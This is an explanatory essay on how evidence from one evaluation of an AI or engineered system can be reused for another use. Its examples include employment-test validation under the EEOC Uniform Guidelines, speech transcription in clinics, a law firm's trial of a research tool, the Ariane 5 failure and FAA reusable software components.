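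The office has a stronger case when it complains about paperwork. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a study correlating test scores with performance, 25 for a study of whether the test measures the right attribute, and 19 for a study of the test's content. It also argues that the cost of this documentation makes employers less willing to try new methods. Compliance with the professional *Standards* is low even though they are much less formal, which suggests that many employers would find the documentation a burden.

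But one of its examples of excessive detail is badly chosen. The Guidelines require employers to report any statistical adjustment for unreliable ratings or for a restricted range of scores. Those adjustments accounted for most of the disagreement about the federal aptitude test, and an employer borrowing a study that didn't report them could easily believe a test worked twice as well as it did.

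### What has changed since June

The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be sued over unequal results (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The government's actions since then have been uneven.

On 24 June, the White House office that reviews regulations extended the EEOC's data collection under the Guidelines until June 2029, without changes. DirectEmployers (2026) traces the renewal to a notice from October 2024, under the previous administration, so it was probably routine and is weak evidence of current policy.

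About a week later, the EEOC announced plans to rescind the Guidelines in two parts. It expected to finish withdrawing its interpretation, including the advice on validation, in November 2026, effective January 2027. Rescinding the record-keeping rules would require a separate proposal and public comment. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) notes that existing requirements stay in effect until the EEOC completes each process.

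The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, acted sooner. Its interim rule removing references to the Guidelines took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies still have much of the same duty without the Guidelines' detailed instructions, because OPM kept the requirements that hiring methods be related to the job, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the work.

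By October, the EEOC had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Private employers would be in a similar position to federal agencies after a rescission. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that Title VII still requires an employer to prove that a test with an unequal effect is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Applicants and state agencies could still bring cases, and some states and cities are adding their own rules, such as mandatory bias audits for automated hiring tools. Employers would lose an officially approved way to prove their case, but courts might still apply the old principles, so an employer that discarded its validation records could lose its best evidence.

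The EEOC also says that its plan would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The Labor Department's copy was still in the federal code in mid-June. One agency could therefore withdraw the rule while another keeps it, which would not help employers find out how much evidence they need.

### A speech recogniser in the consulting room

OpenAI's Whisper turns recorded speech into text. OpenAI released it for general use but cautioned against relying on it in high-stakes settings. Companies still built it into products that write up medical consultations. Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody said, and these can be harder to spot than a misspelling because they form fluent sentences.

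The caution is much like the LSI-R manual's warning against using that score to set a punishment. It usefully makes clear that users have to judge the new use themselves, but it provides no evidence about that use. It is also unclear whether a regulator would step in. Software that only writes down what people said may not count as a medical device in the US, in which case its manufacturer doesn't have to show the FDA that it works.

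Suppose a transcription model adds an invented sentence to the record of one consultation in 100. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day would get one about every three days. An invented remark about the weather does no harm, but an invented allergy may lead other doctors to avoid a useful drug for years. Both errors count equally in an overall error rate. A rate measured on clear recordings of healthy speakers may also understate the errors for patients who pause a lot or speak with difficulty.

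OpenAI could test Whisper on many kinds of speech and explain how each version differs from the last. The transcription company knows what it changed and which microphones its customers use, and it can compare errors across clinics. Only the clinic can check a note against what was said, and it needs the patient's consent and the recording to do so. This is the most important test, and nobody can run it if the company deletes recordings as soon as it has produced the text, perhaps for good privacy reasons. Before using the product, the clinic would have to arrange for a sample of recordings to be kept.

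### Who holds the evidence?

The case for making developers responsible is that they can test once for everybody. They know how they trained the model and have the earlier versions, and a hundred hospitals would otherwise repeat the same work. But developers can only test uses they have thought of, and they rarely see what happens to the patients or applicants affected. If the law held developers responsible for every possible use, they would have a strong reason to forbid most uses in their terms. Under Article 25, that can make testing harder for anyone who goes ahead with a forbidden use.

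The organisation that adopts a model chose the new use, expects to gain from it and can see the results. Mukundan and colleagues place the burden on that organisation. They want an institution that relies on an AI system's claim about someone to write a *validity case*, which states the claim, the evidence for it and the limits within which the institution may rely on it. Others would review the case independently. It would also set out what happens if the evidence fails, when the institution might have to narrow the use, collect more data, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. Reconsidering past decisions matters because a better test for future applicants doesn't help someone who has already been turned away.

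The weakness of this plan is that the adopter wants the earlier evaluation to hold, and may be too small to check whether it does. A clinic with two doctors can check 50 transcripts, but that will probably miss an error that occurs once in 500. The clinic needs the developer's results for rare errors and its own sample for common ones. It makes sense to divide the work here as the Guidelines do, with large users and developers doing the studies that need many cases, and each employer checking whether its own situation differs.

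Regulators hold little of this evidence, but they can make others share it. The correction of MELD depended on records from every transplant centre. An agency could similarly require transcription companies to report serious errors in a common form, so that clinics would learn about problems already found elsewhere. But agencies are slow, and the Guidelines' recent history shows that a government can turn against its own rules after nearly fifty years.

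If none of these parties has to test a new use, the burden falls on the person the model judged. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII comes close to this because it leaves so much for a rejected applicant to prove. The employer has the scores, the performance records and the contract with the test's publisher, and the applicant would usually have to sue to see any of them.

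## How can an evaluation be written so that part of it carries over?

When a developer holds some of the evidence and a user holds the rest, somebody has to check that the two parts fit together. Reynolds proposes doing this with a *projectibility audit*. The name comes from the work of the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who studied when people may project a pattern from cases they have seen onto cases they haven't.

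For each study, the evaluator writes down where it starts and where its conclusion ends, using the five features from the newspaper example: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Two studies form a chain only if the first ends where the second starts. To be comparable, the entries have to specify which cases count, for example "requests logged since March about whether a termination clause is enforceable" rather than "legal tasks".

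Reynolds imagines two accurate studies that together still don't show that a legal research tool's reviewed memos are nearly always right. In one, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In the other, lawyers reviewing the tool's drafts catch 99% of the fabricated citations. But suppose that for 20% of requests the tool fails to find a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow. The first study couldn't detect this because it supplied the texts, and the lawyers in the second were looking only for fabrications. A fifth of the final memos would then contain a serious defect, although both percentages are correct.

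An evaluator who wrote down the outcomes would notice that the first study ends with correct answers and the second starts with fabricated citations. The firm could fill this gap by independently listing the controlling cases for each request and counting how many the memos leave out.

The hospital could make the same mistake. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of the summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information. The newspaper test counted only unsupported statements, so it would not catch omissions. The doctors would miss them too if they checked letters only by looking up each statement in the notes.

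### When reviewers miss more of the better system's mistakes

Two studies can match on all five features and still give a wrong prediction together. Suppose one study relates systems' benchmark scores to defects in their drafts, and another measures how many of those defects reviewers catch. If B is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo, the prediction is:

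P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

For systems with a given score, the rate of the final result is a sum over the states a draft can be in. Each term is the share of those systems' drafts that are in that state, multiplied by the share of those drafts that end in the final result after review.

The study of reviewers usually reports only an average over all systems. That average is safe to use if the benchmark score doesn't help predict how the review will go once the state of the draft is known. Reynolds gives a reason it might help. Weak systems may mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can catch, while strong systems may mostly leave out a case, which nothing in the memo reveals.

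In the following invented example, each system writes 1,000 drafts and the reviewers add no mistakes of their own.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 300 | 100 |
| Defective drafts that reviewers correct | 290 | 70 |
| Defective final memos | 10 | 30 |
| Forecast from the average catch rate | 30 | 10 |

Reviewers correct 360 of the 400 defective drafts, or 90%. Someone who applied that average to both systems would expect the stronger one to leave a third as many defective memos as the weaker one, but it actually leaves three times as many.

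Reviewers may also check good drafts less carefully. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer of financial drafts looked up more figures when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. The experiment tested one AI model and doesn't show that people behave the same way. Still, a hospital that measured how often its doctors caught an error-prone model's mistakes shouldn't assume they would catch the same share of a better model's mistakes.

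An evaluator can find this kind of problem only if someone who knows the work suspects it and both studies recorded the type of defect. Comparing written descriptions won't expose it. With those records, the evaluator may be able to correct the prediction without new data by calculating it separately for omissions and inventions.

The evaluator also checks whether the studies share evidence. Twenty drafts from one model don't count as tests of twenty models, and if the same program scored both studies, any errors it fails to detect will be missed in both. The combined prediction has to include the uncertainty in each estimate it uses.

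### A law firm's study

Reynolds works through a longer example with invented figures. An employment-law group in Ontario wants a research tool to draft one-page memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer will check every memo line by line. The developer has reported a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model.

The firm freezes the configuration and sets aside 200 recent requests of each kind, one per client file, that nobody used while setting up the tool. Before seeing any output, two lawyers separately list the authorities each memo must cite. The tool then drafts every memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases placed near the top of its search results.

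A memo is defective if a citation can't be traced to a source, if a cited passage doesn't support its point, or if a required authority is missing. The firm tolerates a defect rate of 3% after review and decides in advance how to judge the results. The evidence supports using the tool if the upper 95% confidence bound on that rate is below 3% and no final memo contains an untraceable citation. The claim fails if the lower bound is above 3% or if any final memo contains such a citation. Any other result is inconclusive.

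| Requests | Defective drafts, of 200 | Defective after review | 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal search | 38 | 1 | Upper, 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | Upper, 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal search | 52 | 18 | Lower, 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | Lower, 8.41% | Defeated |

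One defect in 200 is a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.35%. That is still under 3%, so the evidence supports using the tool for termination clauses when the search works normally. When the search returns irrelevant results, two defects raise the upper bound to 3.11%, so the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. The firm may collect more cases of this kind to narrow the interval, but it may not add the normal ones. For reasonable notice, 18 defects are too many, and the review also missed two citations that lead nowhere.

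If the firm had pooled the two kinds of request under normal search, 19 defects in 400 memos would have given a lower bound of about 3.1% on the defect rate. The firm would have rejected the tool for both kinds, including the one the tool handles well. The pooled figure would also have hidden that the review reduced defects by 97% for termination clauses but by only 65% for notice.

The rule will often fail to approve a good tool. A tool with a true defect rate of 1% would have only about a 40% chance of meeting the 3% limit with a sample of 200 files, compared with about 89% with a sample of 400. These calculations treat each file as independent, but Reynolds notes that a real study would have to allow for the same lawyers reviewing many files.

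### Extending the old evidence or replacing it

The firm's conclusion doesn't depend on the developer's score. Reynolds suggests checking this by imagining that nobody had run the benchmark. The conclusion would still stand, so the local study has replaced the developer's evidence instead of extending it. The firm still doesn't know whether benchmark scores predict good memos, because it tested only one system. That system's score was the same for all 400 requests, so it can't explain why some memos failed.

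To extend the old evidence, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests and check whether systems with higher scores produced fewer defects. Testing ten systems on 200 requests each would mean reviewing 2,000 memos, but would give only ten data points, each pairing a system's score with its defect rate. Even a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

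Replacement is therefore usually cheaper for a single buyer, because it requires only one system and no theory of legal reasoning. But the result is much less useful to the next firm, whose lawyers, database and clients are different. A developer with hundreds of customers, or a group of firms sharing the cost, has more reason to pay for the larger study. If the scores did predict defects, every later buyer could use them to choose which systems to test.

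### Ariane 5 and an unwritten assumption

Engineers have reused tested parts for much longer than AI developers have. One of their best-known failures began with guidance software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket. The first Ariane 5 ran almost the same software in its guidance units, and it broke up about half a minute after lift-off on 4 June 1996.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a function that aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that staff could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its designers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change working software. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number that depended on this speed became too large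 for its 16 bits, and the unit shut down. The main computer then read the unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, the variable did stay within its limit. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. Engineers also left the real units out of the full-system simulations, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified.

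In Reynolds's terms, the conditions had changed even though the object was nearly the same. The rocket also carried a backup unit, but it ran the same software as the main one and failed a fraction of a second before it. The success of one unit was therefore no reason to expect the other to survive a design error.

The board wanted every mission-critical device to have a "declaration of limitation", and advised engineers to look for hidden assumptions in the code and check them against the new flight. The engineers had relied on an assumption about speed, but the code didn't refer to their justification for it, so the assumption was hard for an outside reviewer to question.

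### Parts that come with their assumptions

*Reusable Software Components* (2004), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a procedure for recording such assumptions. For each certification requirement, a company that makes a component, such as an operating system for aircraft computers, states how much of the requirement the component meets, what it assumes about the aircraft, what evidence it has and what work remains. An aircraft maker that doesn't satisfy an assumption gets no credit for the requirement it applies to. If the component is unchanged and within its stated limits, and the new installation raises no concerns, the FAA doesn't need to review the component's data again.

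Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes a program for digitising speech in an aircraft radio, which the FAA accepted for reuse on specific hardware. Anyone who moved it to other hardware would have to repeat some of the qualification work. In its acceptance letter, the FAA stresses that accepting a component in one project does not mean approving it in another. The component's maker must also keep a list of its users and share reports of problems in service, so that makers of other aircraft can learn of a fault found in one.

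Car makers have a similar arrangement in their safety standard, ISO 26262, which allows companies to develop a "safety element out of context", a part built for a vehicle its designers don't yet know. The designers assume certain conditions, and the company that installs the part checks that they hold. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write these conditions as contracts, in which the part guarantees some behaviour if its assumptions hold. They separate contracts that must hold in every vehicle from those that apply only in some. Their example is a program that moves a lifting arm to a set position on two different construction machines.

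They would write a new safety argument for each machine from the contracts that apply to it. They don't recommend copying the whole argument from one machine to the other, because what matters for safety in one may not matter in the other.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this practice to AI in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose and setting. The paper proposes reusable templates that developers fill in with the claims and evidence for each system. A template saves the next developer some of the work of deciding what to argue, but they still need evidence about the new system.

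The analogy with engineering is limited because nobody can specify a language model's behaviour as exactly as an engineer can specify the largest number a variable can hold. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities after training it. A developer can list the conditions it tested and the error rates it found, but this is weaker than a guarantee. The company that supplies the model may also update it in ways the user can't control, and the safety case then no longer describes the configuration in use.

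### What the developer should publish

A later user can reuse an evaluation only if its report keeps the details that matter for the new use. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 6.8 points in the median comparison. A reader who saw only the average scores would have missed most of this movement.

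Average agreement between graders can be just as misleading. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) compared a language model's grades for 54 outputs with the author's labels. They agreed on 66.7% to 98.1% of outputs, depending on the kind of label. But the model's safety-risk grade matched the author's label on none of the outputs the author labelled risky. The pilot was tiny, but a user who wanted a grader to find risky outputs would need that result far more than the overall agreement.

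Developers should publish results for each test item, along with the exact model version, prompts, tool settings and scoring rules. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already produces such data, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the total. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format for results and a public collection of them, so users don't have to work out each developer's file format.

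Some of this material shouldn't be public. Patient records are private, and later models might train on published test questions. Reynolds would accept secure access or an independent auditor instead. The FAA similarly lets a third party hold a component's source code while the regulator can still inspect it.

The report should also state which uses the evidence doesn't support. In the same pilot study, Reynolds limits the evaluation to diagnosing problems with test items, graders and particular configurations, and says that ranking vendors or certifying a product would need separate evidence. Such limits are easy to ignore if they appear only in a manual, as the LSI-R's warning did. Mukundan and colleagues propose putting them in the product's interface and staff procedures.

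Finally, the developer should list the changes that call for a new test. An update rarely makes every part of an evaluation out of date. For the hospital, the list might look like this:

| Change | Test again | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Drafts, and letters after review | Rules for choosing cases, reference answers, scoring rules |
| The hospital adds psychiatric wards | Drafts and reviewed letters for psychiatric patients | Results for the existing wards |
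| Doctors get less time to review each letter | Letters after review | Error rates in unreviewed drafts |

### What the hospital has to add

Only the hospital can sample its patients' notes, have its doctors prepare reference answers, and score letters before and after its own review. It can also find out whether a mistake reached a family doctor or harmed a patient. To do this properly, the hospital needs the developer to announce changes to the model and its safeguards. The developer also needs to hear about failures its own tests missed.

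For each assumption, Reynolds would have the evaluator say who can produce the evidence. If nobody can find out whether mistakes reach patients, the hospital isn't ready to claim that they don't. Mukundan and colleagues would also have the hospital name someone with the power to suspend the system.

### Is this just Kane's method again?

Reynolds accepts that Kane's method already covers whatever connects one study to the next, but points out that Kane's warning about the weakest link in a chain of reasoning assumes the studies form a chain. A testing organisation that runs all its own studies can plan them to connect. With AI, a developer, an outside tester and a hospital may each run a study for their own reasons, and somebody combines the results later.

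The audit is therefore more of a checklist than a new theory, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions. Reynolds suggests testing this by comparing evaluators who use it with evaluators who don't. An evaluator can also fill in every entry using poor evidence, or keep narrowing a claim until it passes. Writing down the claim before the test makes such narrowing harder but doesn't prevent it.

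### Does it cost too much?

The law firm's study would be expensive. Two lawyers would each prepare lists of authorities for 400 requests, which would take 800 hours at an hour per list. Other lawyers would then review 800 drafts, and scorers would mark each draft before and after the review.

Reynolds doesn't present this design as a minimum. A smaller firm could check a modest sample of closed files, run the tool alongside normal work without sending out its memos, and record any incidents. That evidence would support only a narrower, conditional use, and the firm would have to treat the rate of rare failures as unknown. This might be enough for a low-stakes drafting aid, but a tool whose memos go to court without another check would need more evidence.

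Much of the work also goes into the first evaluation. If the developer updates the model, the firm needs new drafts, reviews and scores, but it can keep the lists, which took 800 hours, unless the law has changed. The FAA similarly expects a component's first approval to take extra work and later ones to take less, and it requires everyone involved to agree from the start that the component is for reuse. An AI customer usually has no such agreement. If it pays for the first evaluation and publishes the results, its competitors may save more than it does, so customers have good reason to share the cost, as the Uniform Guidelines encourage employers to do.
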